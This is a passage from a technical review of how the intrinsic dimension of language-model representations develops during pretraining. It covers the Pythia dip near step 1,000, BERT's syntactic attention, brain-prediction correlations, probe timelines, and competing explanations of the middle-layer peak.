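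Coupling also changes how similar a sentence's nearest neighbours are. Three independent choices allow only 125,000 possible sentences, so in a set of 10,000, about a dozen others share eight of a given sentence's twelve variable words. With twelve independent choices, the closest match typically shares three or four. TwoNN therefore estimates dimension at very different scales in the two conditions, and the difference between the estimates doesn't measure how many extra features the model has. Comparisons between checkpoints are safer because they use the same sentences.

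### The dip near step 1,000

In all three models, intrinsic dimension fell sharply just before step 1,000, and its distribution across the layers then changed. By the end of training, the layers had clearly different dimensions on coherent sentences but similar ones on shuffled sentences. The same drop and redistribution occurred at about the same time on passages from the Pile, so the template did not cause them.

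Lee and colleagues compared these curves with accuracy on seven benchmarks. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ consist of science questions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can resolve ambiguous references, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. Lee and colleagues report that performance improves rapidly at about step 1,000, but they show the scores only as curves and don't give the gain for each task. Biderman and colleagues published final scores, which show how much each model gained over the whole of training.

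| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | 410M, final | 1.4B, final | 6.9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | about 0% | 52% | 62% | 67% |
| SciQ | 25% | 81% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | about 25% | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| PIQA | 50% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 54% | 57% | 61% |
| ARC Challenge | about 25% | 21% | 26% | 31% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 22% | 21% | 25% |

Only the first four benchmarks could show a large rise near step 1,000. On LogiQA, none of the three models finished above chance. "Linguistic ability" in this comparison therefore mostly means predicting the last word of a passage and answering fairly easy questions about science and everyday objects. None of the seven benchmarks tests grammar on its own.

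A larger set of training runs confirms the timing of the gains. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each, giving ten runs per size with the originals. Accuracy improved mostly after step 1,000, and runs of the same size followed similar curves. But all the models stayed at chance on ARC Challenge, LogiQA and WinoGrande.

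### When shuffling collapse begins

In a fully trained model, shuffling the text lowers the intrinsic dimension of the last-token vectors. To see when in pretraining this drop first appears, Lee and colleagues tracked the gap in dimension between sentences with k = 1 and k = 4, separately for coherent and shuffled text.

Before training, intrinsic dimension was already higher for sentences with more independent choices, whether or not the words were in order. A network with random weights evidently passes on some of the variety of its input. During training, this difference in dimension persisted on coherent text and settled at around 25 in models of different sizes. On shuffled text, it shrank at around step 1,000 and stayed small.

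Linear dimension, measured by the 99 percent PCA cutoff, did not collapse on shuffled text as intrinsic dimension did. Its level still shifted near step 1,000 on both coherent and shuffled text, so the transition is visible in both measures.

Lee and colleagues infer that intrinsic dimension reflects the meaning of the sentences, while linear dimension reflects their surface variety. They estimated surface variety from the size of each dataset after compression with gzip. In seven of nine fully trained models, linear dimension had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with compressed size. The correlations for intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.36 to 0.05. Pythia-160M, one of the two models with a lower linear correlation, had a few very large coordinates, so fewer than 50 directions accounted for 99 percent of the variance in some layers.

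The near-zero correlations are less striking than they look, because each is calculated from only eight datasets. Intrinsic dimension rises with the number of choices among both the four coherent datasets and the four shuffled ones. But shuffling makes a dataset harder to compress while lowering its intrinsic dimension, which cancels the trend within each group when all eight datasets are pooled. Intrinsic dimension therefore responds to surface variety, and the argument that it reflects meaning depends almost entirely on the effect of shuffling.

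Shuffling template sentences also changes which word comes last. A coherent sentence always ends in an occupation, such as "banker", while a shuffled one can end in any of its words, including "the". Since the cloud consists of last-token vectors, some of the collapse could come from this change in the final word. The shuffled sentences are the same at every checkpoint, so the gap must shrink because of something the model learned, but that might just be to represent the final word more strongly. Shuffling every word except the last would test this. Cheng and colleagues also saw the collapse on ordinary text, where this objection is weaker because their sequences could end at any word even before shuffling.

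The effect of shuffling also depends on sentence length. With five-word sentences such as "The teacher feeds the dog", shuffling hardly changed the intrinsic dimension, and the difference grew as the sentences became longer. This could still fit the link with meaning, because shuffling a short sentence may destroy little of its meaning. A reader can still guess from the shuffled words that the teacher is feeding the dog.

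### Syntax and dimension in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder BERT from three random seeds to find out when its attention heads begin to link grammatically related words, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. In one of their examples, a model that has to fill in "nests" would attend to the verb "builds" and the adjective "ugly". They scored this structure by checking how often the attention weights pointed to the correct grammatical partner in 1,000 annotated Wall Street Journal documents.

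They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ minimally, with only one acceptable sentence in each pair. A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score, so guessing yields 50 percent. For each measure f, they dated the onset of rapid improvement as the step t where the slope increased most, which is the step that maximises

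[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

for a fixed interval Δ. This formula picks out a step even if the curve is smooth, so it can't show on its own that a change is sudden. The team therefore also tried continuous scores in place of accuracy, and the size of the weights in place of training steps. The breaks remained.

The model's prediction error dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP rose shortly afterwards, while the error was still falling.

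Chen and colleagues found that BERT's intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, declined over most of training, especially steeply just before the attention structure appeared. It then rose abruptly until grammatical ability set in, and declined again afterwards. Lee and colleagues compare this with the dip they found in Pythia, and in both cases dimension is low shortly before scores improve. But according to their description, Chen and colleagues measured only the last layer, using the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of each text, so the result cannot show whether a middle-layer peak formed at the same time.

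Chen and colleagues then changed the training itself. They added a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

Here γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically related words i and j, and the sum runs over all such pairs in the text. A positive λ suppresses the structure by penalising attention between related words, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The team trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before testing it.

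| Training | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the attention structure was suppressed throughout training, neither it nor grammatical ability had a clear onset. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the scores support a weaker claim. The suppressed models lost the abrupt improvement and some final accuracy, but they still scored 67 percent on BLiMP, keeping about 70 percent of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discourages a model from attending to words that are often the most informative, so it may hurt performance for reasons that have little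 to do with grammar.

The experiment is still the best causal evidence from either study, but it manipulates attention rather than dimension. Nobody held dimension fixed while the attention structure formed, or changed dimension without changing attention. The rise in dimension could therefore be part of how BERT acquires grammar, or a side effect of the attention structure forming.

### The learning rate is still rising

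Pythia's learning-rate warm-up lasts about 3 billion tokens. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, it ends at

3,000,000,000 / 2,097,152 ≈ step 1,430

The dip, the start of shuffling collapse and the first gains on benchmarks all fall within learning-rate warm-up. If the learning rate rises linearly, it reaches 36 percent of its maximum at step 512 and 70 percent at step 1,000. Other things being equal, each update then changes the weights about twice as much at step 1,000 as at step 512. The larger updates could speed up both the geometric change and the gain in ability, even if neither depended on the other.

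Comparing the three model sizes doesn't remove the problem, because all Pythia models train for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order. The additional seeds from van der Wal and colleagues don't remove it either, because they vary the initial weights and the data but keep the other training settings the same.

BERT provides some evidence against warm-up as the main cause. Its warm-up ended at step 10,000, and its prediction error began to drop at step 20,000, so a transition of this kind can evidently happen without a rising learning rate. The transitions in BERT and Pythia also occur after similar amounts of text. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, so steps 20,000 to 30,000 correspond to about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. In Pythia, step 1,000 corresponds to 2.1 billion. This similarity may be a coincidence, since BERT predicts only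 about 15 percent of its tokens and Pythia predicts nearly all of them.

A direct test would change only the length of the warm-up. *Learning to Read Out*, a study of the output matrix that scores the vocabulary, describes a suitable pair of training runs. Both use Pythia-like models with 31 million parameters and the same starting weights, but one has a warm-up of 1,430 steps and the other 715. Measuring intrinsic dimension at each layer in both runs would show whether the timing of the dip changes with the length of the warm-up. If the dip came at the same step in both, the warm-up probably doesn't determine when it occurs.

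### What else a model learns in this period

Early in training, language models go through stages in which their predictions resemble simple word statistics. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, traced these stages in more than 1,400 checkpoints by comparing each model's probabilities with n-gram probabilities. An n-gram probability is the probability of a word given only the previous n − 1 words, so for n = 1 it is how common the word is.

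The models' predictions most closely matched word frequency first, then two-word statistics, then statistics for progressively longer sequences, up to five words, the longest tested. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones weakened, especially in larger models. These statistics, together with a measure of how similar a word's meaning is to its context, accounted for up to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to individual words.

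The order was the same in transformers and in two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without ordinary attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained all three on identical data, and from step 80 on, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. The stages therefore don't depend on attention heads. The checkpoints are public, so someone could measure whether Mamba and RWKV also have a dip in intrinsic dimension. If they do, the dip more likely comes from the changing statistics of prediction than from a mechanism specific to transformers.

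Specialised attention heads also form around this time. The best-known are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", for example, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which induction heads form after about 2.5 billion training tokens, and several kinds of specialised heads in Pythia form between 2 and 10 billion. In Pythia, 2.5 billion tokens is about step 1,200.

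Induction heads could well contribute to the benchmark gains, since the answer to a LAMBADA passage may appear earlier in the passage. They are a less obvious cause of the dip in dimension, because the dip also occurs on Lee and colleagues' template sentences, which repeat hardly any word except "the" and so give an induction head little to copy.

Benchmark scores may also lag behind what a model's representations contain, because they measure what the model can express. *Learning to Read Out* gives the example of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 reading "The keys to the cabinet". The final vector favours "is" when scored with the output matrix from the same checkpoint, but "are" when scored with the output matrix of the finished model. The vector already carried the information that the subject was plural, but the checkpoint's output matrix had not yet learned to use it.

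The same study finds that Pythia's output matrix reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training (roughly steps 570 to 1,570). In the 31-million-parameter models, raising the learning rate of this matrix alone closed the gap between information and expression sooner, with little effect on the final loss. So the time when scores begin to rise can change even if everything before the output matrix learns under the same settings. Some of the coincidence that Lee and colleagues found between the dip in dimension and the rise in scores could therefore reflect the change in the output matrix, with the relevant knowledge already in the middle layers.

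The table puts these changes on Pythia's timescale.

| Change | Pythia training steps |
|---|---|
| Small models begin to learn gender agreement (van der Wal and colleagues) | 100–1,000 |
| Output matrix reorganises (*Learning to Read Out*) | about 570–1,570 |
| Intrinsic dimension dips (Lee and colleagues) | shortly before 1,000 |
| Shuffling collapse begins and benchmark scores rise (Lee and colleagues) | about 1,000 |
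| Induction heads and other specialised heads form (studies cited by van der Wal and colleagues) | about 1,000–5,000 |
| Warm-up ends | about 1,430 |
| Middle-layer peak grows (Cheng and colleagues) | 512–143,000 |

Most of these changes overlap in time, so timing alone is not enough reason to single out the dip in dimension and the benchmark scores as related.

### How precisely the curves can date a change

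The logarithmic time axis in such plots makes gradual gains look sudden, so the plots can't show that a model passed a threshold. Suppose each training step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a model's score and its maximum, and 63 percent of the initial gap has closed by step 3,000. The gap is then 3 percent closed at step 100, 28 percent at step 1,000 and 96 percent at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply around step 1,000, although the score improved fastest per step at the beginning.

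This objection applies less to the dip in dimension, because stretching the time axis can change how steep a fall looks but can't turn a steady rise into a fall followed by a recovery.

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely the changes in dimension and accuracy can be dated. Pythia has consecutive checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. If dimension reached its minimum at step 550 and accuracy began to rise at step 950, both changes would first show up at the step 1,000 checkpoint and look simultaneous, despite being more than 800 million tokens apart. The order matters because a geometric change that comes after a gain in ability can't have caused it, and the public checkpoints are too sparse to establish that order. The order is clearer in BERT, where the relevant period lasted about 10,000 steps and the changes came in the same sequence in all three seeds.

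The Pythia curves for dimension also come from a single training run per size. Lee and colleagues' error bands describe variation between their five sets of sentences, so they don't show how much the timing of the dip would vary if the model were trained again. It may not vary much, since van der Wal and colleagues found similar accuracy curves across seeds, but no one has reported the dimension for those runs.

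Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same size with different seeds chose the same answer, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the runs were just starting to do better than guessing, and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, even though accuracy improved. The runs may have all relied on the same simple word statistics around step 1,000 and developed differently later, which would fit the n-gram stages.

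### Later growth of the peak and later gains

At step 1,000, intrinsic dimension fell and was then redistributed across layers. The middle-layer peak in Pythia-6.9B kept growing for the rest of training, which was more than 99 percent of the total. If the first benchmark gains required a high peak, they should have come much later.

A weaker relation is still possible. The redistribution could start the process that produces the peak, and further growth of the peak could accompany further gains on language tasks. Larger Pythia models continue to improve after step 1,000. But a correlation between the peak's growth and these gains would be weak evidence, for the same reason as the correlation Li and colleagues found between effective rank and SciQ accuracy.

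The early transition is not enough for some abilities. Shuffling collapse began at around step 1,000 in every model size that Lee and colleagues tracked, but models with up to 410 million parameters never rose above chance on three of the seven benchmarks. Other changes happen too late to be part of the transition. In Biderman and colleagues' arithmetic tests of Pythia, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only after about step 65,000 and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

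The most useful tests of the relation are cases where training time doesn't predict ability, and the runs of van der Wal and colleagues include two kinds. In models with up to 160 million parameters, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy for their size. If the dimension profile tracks ability, its trend should change in the small models when their accuracy drops, and the two outlying runs should have unusual profiles. If the profile develops the same way regardless of accuracy, dimension and ability probably changed together at step 1,000 only because so much else was changing then.

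## Whether the peak forms when middle layers become useful for probes and brain prediction

A probe uses only one layer's vectors, so it is better suited to studying the middle-layer peak than a benchmark, which scores the model's final output and can't show which layers improved. Researchers can also test a layer by using its vectors to predict the brain activity of people who hear the same text. If the predictions are accurate, the layer carries information that the brain also responds to, though the score doesn't show which information.

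If the peak in intrinsic dimension marks the layers where abstract representations form, those layers should get better at both probing tasks and brain prediction as the peak grows. When the peak moves to another layer, the best layer for these tests should move with it.

### Predicting brain activity from each layer

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) ran the brain test on Pythia-6.9B. They used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, and the scanner measured each voxel about 33,000 times, once every two seconds.

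Cheng and Antonello gave the model each word of the stories with at least 256 tokens of context, and saved the vector at every layer. They resampled these vectors to match the timing of the scans and fitted a linear map for each voxel:

predicted activity at scan t = w₁·x(t − 1) + w₂·x(t − 2) + w₃·x(t − 3) + w₄·x(t − 4)

Here x(t) is the layer's vector for the words heard around scan t, and each w is a list of weights. The map uses vectors from two to eight seconds earlier because blood flow responds slowly to neural activity. Each vector has 4,096 entries and each voxel needs 16,384 weights, so the fitting method (ridge regression) penalises large weights. A layer's score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

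They estimated intrinsic dimension on 10,000 twenty-word passages from the Pile, not on the podcast stories, by applying GRIDE to last-token vectors. The dimension therefore describes how a layer handles text in general, and the peak cannot be due to anything peculiar to the stories. They made both measurements at nine checkpoints (steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000).

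### Where the two maxima settle

Intrinsic dimension and brain prediction both rose during training, and by the end both were highest at layer 13 of 32. Their correlation, pooled over layers and checkpoints, was 0.94. The dimension peak had started at a different layer. Cheng and Antonello rightly conclude that the peak's position isn't a trivial product of the architecture, because the architecture stayed the same while the peak moved.

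The distance the peak moved is less certain, because Cheng and Antonello chose the GRIDE scale, k, by eye at each checkpoint. They used k = 16 at steps 1,000 and 2,000, k = 64 at steps 3,000 and 4,000, then 32 and finally 16 again. In the finished Pythia-6.9B, halving or doubling k leaves the peak at layer 13, but in Pythia-410M doubling k moves the peak from layer 12 to layer 16. The changes in k could therefore explain some of the peak's early movement. The growth in dimension looks more robust, because Cheng and Antonello confirm the earlier finding of Cheng and colleagues that dimension generally rises at all layers during pretraining.

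Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, repeated the analysis at eight of the nine checkpoints and added recordings from electrodes on the surface of nine people's brains (ECoG). The pooled correlation was 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG. In the finished model, the maxima were close together, at layer 13 for dimension, 14 for fMRI prediction and 11 for ECoG prediction.

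The dimension peak and the layers that best predict brain activity don't coincide in every model. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used image captions to predict brain activity during visual perception. In both Qwen3 and KaLM Embedding, the layers that predicted it best came immediately after the last high-dimensional phase. This is closer to Valeriani and colleagues' finding that semantic information is best expressed in the layers after the peak.

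### Composition, then prediction

Cheng and Antonello explain their result by dividing the layers into two phases. In the composition phase, earlier layers combine words into an increasingly rich description of the text, which raises both intrinsic dimension and brain prediction performance. In the prediction phase, later layers reduce this description to what is needed to predict the next token, and both measures fall.

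To find the boundary between the two phases, they estimated how well each layer predicts the next token. They fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to those of the last layer, applied the model's output matrix and computed the surprisal. In OPT-1.3B, brain prediction was best at layer 17 of 24, where surprisal also began to drop sharply. The transition was more gradual in Pythia, the model whose training they followed, so the evidence for two distinct phases is weaker there.

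Cheng and Antonello also report that the best layer for brain prediction moves towards the input as models grow and train for longer. They infer that training compresses composition into fewer layers. The evidence on training comes from one run, and the later paper's figures don't support the trend with size. The best layer for predicting fMRI responses moves slightly later in the OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, from layer 8 of 12 to 17 of 24 and 29 of 40, or 67, 71 and 73 percent of the way through the network. In the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, it lies at 33, 50 and 44 percent.

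### What a correlation of 0.94 can hide

A pooled correlation can be high simply because both quantities grow during training. Suppose that at each checkpoint, dimension and brain prediction each have an average level across layers, and that the two levels rise together perfectly. Suppose also that individual layers scatter around these levels, with no relation between a layer's dimension and its brain score. If B is the variance of the levels and W the variance of the scatter, with both quantities on the same scale, the pooled correlation is

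r = B / (B + W)

If the standard deviation of the levels is four times that of the layers, r is 16/17, or 0.94. The published figure could therefore arise without any agreement between layers.

Across the layers of the final checkpoint, though, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction is 0.90. A high correlation is less impressive here because neighbouring layers are similar and any two curves with a hump in the middle will correlate. Averaging also raises the correlation. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello got 0.94 for Pythia-6.9B after averaging the fMRI scores over voxels and people, but the average correlation for single well-predicted voxels was only 0.57 to 0.66.

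Neither paper reports the correlation between the two profiles within each earlier checkpoint. Those seven or eight values would show whether the profiles already matched while the peak was forming or only after it had settled.

The same problem affects the comparison with surprisal. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found that intrinsic dimension explained differences between layers in how well they predict fMRI responses, and that surprisal added nothing. Surprisal falls steadily towards the output in language models, so it can't match a curve that is highest in the middle. A fairer comparison would use a simple curve that also peaks in the middle, based only on each layer's distance from the middle of the network.

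Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, show how to control for shared growth. They studied four Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters at 19 checkpoints, using fMRI data from five people who read 1,000 sentences. Instead of intrinsic dimension, they measured two properties of the token vectors within a sentence. Curvature is the average angle by which the path from token to token turns. Entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, here without centring. They then fitted

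brain score = β · geometry + γ · log(step) + a constant for each layer

The constants remove stable differences between layers, and the log term removes a steady trend over training. In Pythia-1B, lower curvature was still associated with better brain prediction, significantly in four of six comparisons. Entropy's raw correlation with brain prediction was about −0.6, but its coefficient β was positive in all six comparisons and significant in three. A shared trend over training can evidently distort the apparent direction of a relationship as well as its strength.

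The control is incomplete because the log term removes only a trend that is linear on a logarithmic axis. If brain scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, some shared growth remains. A separate constant for each checkpoint would remove all of it. Cheng and Antonello's data would allow this analysis without new scans.

The correlation also depends on how dimension is measured. Across the layers of the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, brain prediction correlated at 0.86 with the 99 percent PCA cutoff, almost as high as with GRIDE, but at −0.05 with the participation ratio, which generally increases towards the output instead of peaking in the middle. The PCA cutoff counts many weaker directions that hardly affect the participation ratio, and these may be the ones that matter for predicting brain activity. The result doesn't depend on using a nonlinear estimator. In OPT-13B, the linear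 PCA cutoff correlated more strongly with brain prediction than GRIDE did, at 0.96 compared with 0.85.

High dimension alone is not enough for good brain prediction. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello assigned a random vector to each word and passed it through random sine-like functions. The fMRI score of these features levelled off at about 0.04 once their intrinsic dimension passed 150, while the best layers of the trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower dimension. The team also trained one layer of a speech model to imitate Llama-3-8B's representations, which improved brain prediction without raising the dimension. When they trained the same layer on fMRI data instead, both brain prediction and dimension increased.

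### When probes can read grammar and meaning

Most probing research looks for the layers where syntax is easiest to read, according to the review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026). Fewer studies repeat the probes across checkpoints to find out when information becomes readable.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed BERT models at 58 checkpoints from each of five random seeds, covering 2 million steps. Their nine tasks include identifying parts of speech, grammatically dependent words, and expressions that refer to the same person or thing (coreference).

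Probe accuracy alone can be misleading, because even probes trained on untrained models scored above 60 percent on parts of speech and coreference. This is probably because a probe can memorise which random vector belongs to which word. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. A short codelength means a simple probe can read the information reliably. They compared each checkpoint's codelength with that of the untrained model.

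Both measures improved most between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to seven of the tasks, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The gains began around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off near step 10,000, except in the smallest models. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) studied an ALBERT model, a relative of BERT, and found that the performance of a probe for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked around step 150,000 and then fell slightly.

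| Information | Model | When probes can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | BERT | near final accuracy by step 10,000 |
| Grammatical dependencies, coreference | BERT | most gains by step 10,000, converging near 100,000 |
| Names of people, organisations and places | BERT | still improving after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another | BERT | early gains, then a small rise after step 100,000 |
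| Seven tasks in syntax and meaning | Pythia, up to 410M | from step 1,000, mostly level by 10,000 |
| Semantic roles | ALBERT | best near step 150,000 |

The steep gains occur after a similar number of weight updates in BERT and Pythia, but after very different amounts of text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put 10,000 BERT steps at 133 million tokens, which Pythia processes in about 63 steps. Pythia's gains also continue well beyond the learning-rate warm-up, which ends near step 1,430, so warm-up can't account for all of them.

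These probes combine all the layers, so they show when information becomes available more clearly than where it is. Each probe learns a weight αᵢ for every layer i, and the sum of αᵢ · i gives the average depth at which it finds useful information. In BERT, this depth fell into the lower half of the network between steps 100 and 1,000, then climbed until about step 10,000. Over the next several hundred thousand steps, syntax settled in the middle layers, topic moved lower, and sentiment moved higher. The most useful layers in BERT therefore moved towards the output during the fastest gains, whereas Cheng and Antonello describe a drift towards the input in Pythia.

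### Comparing the dates

Two teams have measured both brain prediction and intrinsic dimension at every layer of the same checkpoints, but none of the studies discussed here has done this for probe performance and dimension. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello ran probes only on finished models. The closest comparison comes from two separate studies of Pythia-410M, in which Lee and colleagues tracked dimension and van der Wal and colleagues ran probes. Dimension dipped just before step 1,000, and the probes began to improve at about the same time.

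The timing matches less well later in training. The probe scores were mostly level by step 10,000, or 7 percent of training, while the peak in Pythia-6.9B kept growing to the end. The probes can probably detect most of the grammatical information they test for long before the peak reaches its full height, unless the larger model learns it much later than the smaller ones. The later growth could reflect information that keeps accumulating, such as knowledge of names, or changes that the probes don't detect. A more compact encoding of the same grammar is a less likely explanation, since codelength in Pythia also stabilised near step 10,000.

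Brain prediction follows the later growth more closely, but its onset is hard to date because Cheng and Antonello's first checkpoint is at step 1,000, after the dip in dimension. Liu and colleagues started at step 1 and found that by step 64, if not earlier, layers 4 to 15 of Pythia-1B predicted activity in the temporal lobe better than the other layers. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, so this mainly shows that the early layers predict worse than the rest. Still, deeper layers seem to have some of their advantage before the model has learned much, and perhaps before it has a dimension peak.

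Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, found that as OLMo-2-7B trained, it came to predict activity in the left half of the brain, which is dominant for language, better than activity in the right. This asymmetry appeared at around 10 billion tokens, together with the model's ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, while scores on reasoning and world knowledge rose later. The study used the best layer for each voxel, so its curves can't show whether the middle layers changed first.

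In the same study, OLMo-2-7B, which trained mostly on English, developed both its grammar scores and the asymmetry later in French and Chinese. Researchers could use this delay to separate the effect of learning a language from that of training time, by measuring each layer's intrinsic dimension on texts in all three languages at the same checkpoints. If the peak depends on what the model has learned about a language, it should form later for French and Chinese text than for English. If it forms at the same step in all three, its growth probably has more to do with general changes in the network than with grammar.

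## Explanations of the peak and experiments that test them

If the peak formed later for French than for English, that would show that it depends on learning a language, but not what the extra dimensions contain. Four plausible explanations of the peak make different predictions about which texts will have the highest dimension and what will happen to a model that can't form a peak.

### Four explanations

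Cheng and colleagues favour the abstraction explanation, in which the peak layers hold features of grammar and meaning, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The more of these features a model computes, the more independent ways it has to tell two sentences apart. This would explain why the performance of probes for grammar and meaning levels off inside the peak. When Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tuned a speech model to predict brain activity, probes could read semantic features more easily as the model's intrinsic dimension rose. If the abstraction explanation is right, two sets of sentences with equally varied words should differ in dimension when one set has more grammatical structure, and the difference should appear around the peak.

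The extra dimensions could instead hold memorised word sequences and details of the context, such as which words came earlier. Li and colleagues found that memorisation of short phrases rose during the expansion phase, and Mabrok attributes the growth of dimension through the early layers to the model integrating context. Shuffling destroys familiar phrases as thoroughly as it destroys grammar, so the collapse under shuffling fits the memorisation explanation equally well. If this explanation is right, dimension should be high for text that closely resembles the training data and lower for grammatical sentences made of unlikely word combinations. However, the accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' word-content probes tended to recover only after the peak, which fits poorly with the idea that the extra dimensions hold details of the context.

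The input explanation is that the peak layers preserve variety already in the text. Untrained Pythia models have a higher dimension for sentences with more independent choices, so training might only make the network better at passing that variety on. If so, two sets of sentences with equal variety should have the same dimension, whatever their structure. One problem for this view is that the dimension collapses when words are shuffled, even though shuffling adds variety. A defender could reply that a trained network is adapted to normal word order and loses information about text in any other order.

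Finally, the peak may be a by-product of training that doesn't contribute to the model's abilities. Almost everything about a network changes as it learns to predict text, so the peak would correlate with most abilities even if none of them depended on it. If the peak is a by-product, a model without one would learn just as much, provided it reached the same prediction error.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello fall between the first and last of these views. They regard high dimension as a symptom of learning rich features, because high-dimensional random features predicted brain activity poorly. The peak would then show where abstract features are, but the number of dimensions would have no effect of its own. They also call high dimension necessary for good brain prediction, but their experiments don't establish that, because they never lowered the dimension of good features and one of their tuned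 layers improved without a rise in dimension.

### What kind of complexity raises dimension

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of sentences that differ in one kind of complexity. The researchers applied TwoNN to the last-token representations of six finished models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-12B. As a reference, they located each model's middle-layer peak on ordinary Wikipedia text.

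| Simpler sentence | More complex sentence | Where the complex set has the higher dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting | The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting | from around the peak onwards |
| The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | mostly before the peak |
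| The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold | most layers, by a small amount |

The first pair contrasts coordination, which places clauses side by side, with subordination, which nests one clause inside another. The main experiment used four clauses per sentence and 50,000 sentence pairs, split into five sets. The two sentences in each pair differ only in using "and" or "that", so both types of sentence have the same variety of nouns and verbs, and both sentences in a pair end in the same word. The dimension curves for the two types overlap in the early layers and then separate, typically at the peak or just before it. In Qwen-2.5-14B they separate considerably earlier. The difference is clear with four clauses, usually smaller with three, and slight or absent with two.

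The abstraction explanation predicts this result, but the input explanation can't account for it without an added assumption about structure. The result is also evidence against memorised word sequences as an explanation. The sentences combine nouns and verbs at random, and a chain of three "that" clauses has a higher dimension than a chain of "and" clauses, even though it is probably rarer in ordinary text.

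It is harder to rule out that the extra dimensions hold detail about the context. In the subordinated sentence, everything after the first "that" is what the blacksmith is babbling, so the last token's vector may need to retain more about the earlier clauses. Training a probe to recover the first noun from that vector would test this. If the noun were equally easy to recover from both kinds of sentence, the extra dimensions would more likely describe how the clauses relate.

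The second pair keeps the words but moves the relative clause into the middle of the sentence, which linguists call centre embedding. People find such sentences harder because they have to remember "the potters" until they reach the verb. In the models, centre embedding raises dimension mostly before the peak. After that, the two curves merge, and in four of the six models they cross. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the simpler sentence gains dimensions late because it ends inside a nested clause, and they measure at that point. Sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which don't end in a nested clause, have no late rise, which supports this explanation.

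Nesting therefore affects the peak and the layers after it, while a long gap between subject and verb has an earlier effect. This difference is some evidence against the alternative explanation that dimension simply follows how hard a text is to predict. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) does report a correlation between a prompt's intrinsic dimension and its surprisal, and all the complex sets of Baroni and colleagues have higher surprisal than the simple ones. But in Llama-3-8B, subordination and centre embedding raise the average surprisal per token by similar amounts (0.26 and 0.24), so the two contrasts should have similar profiles if surprisal alone determined dimension.

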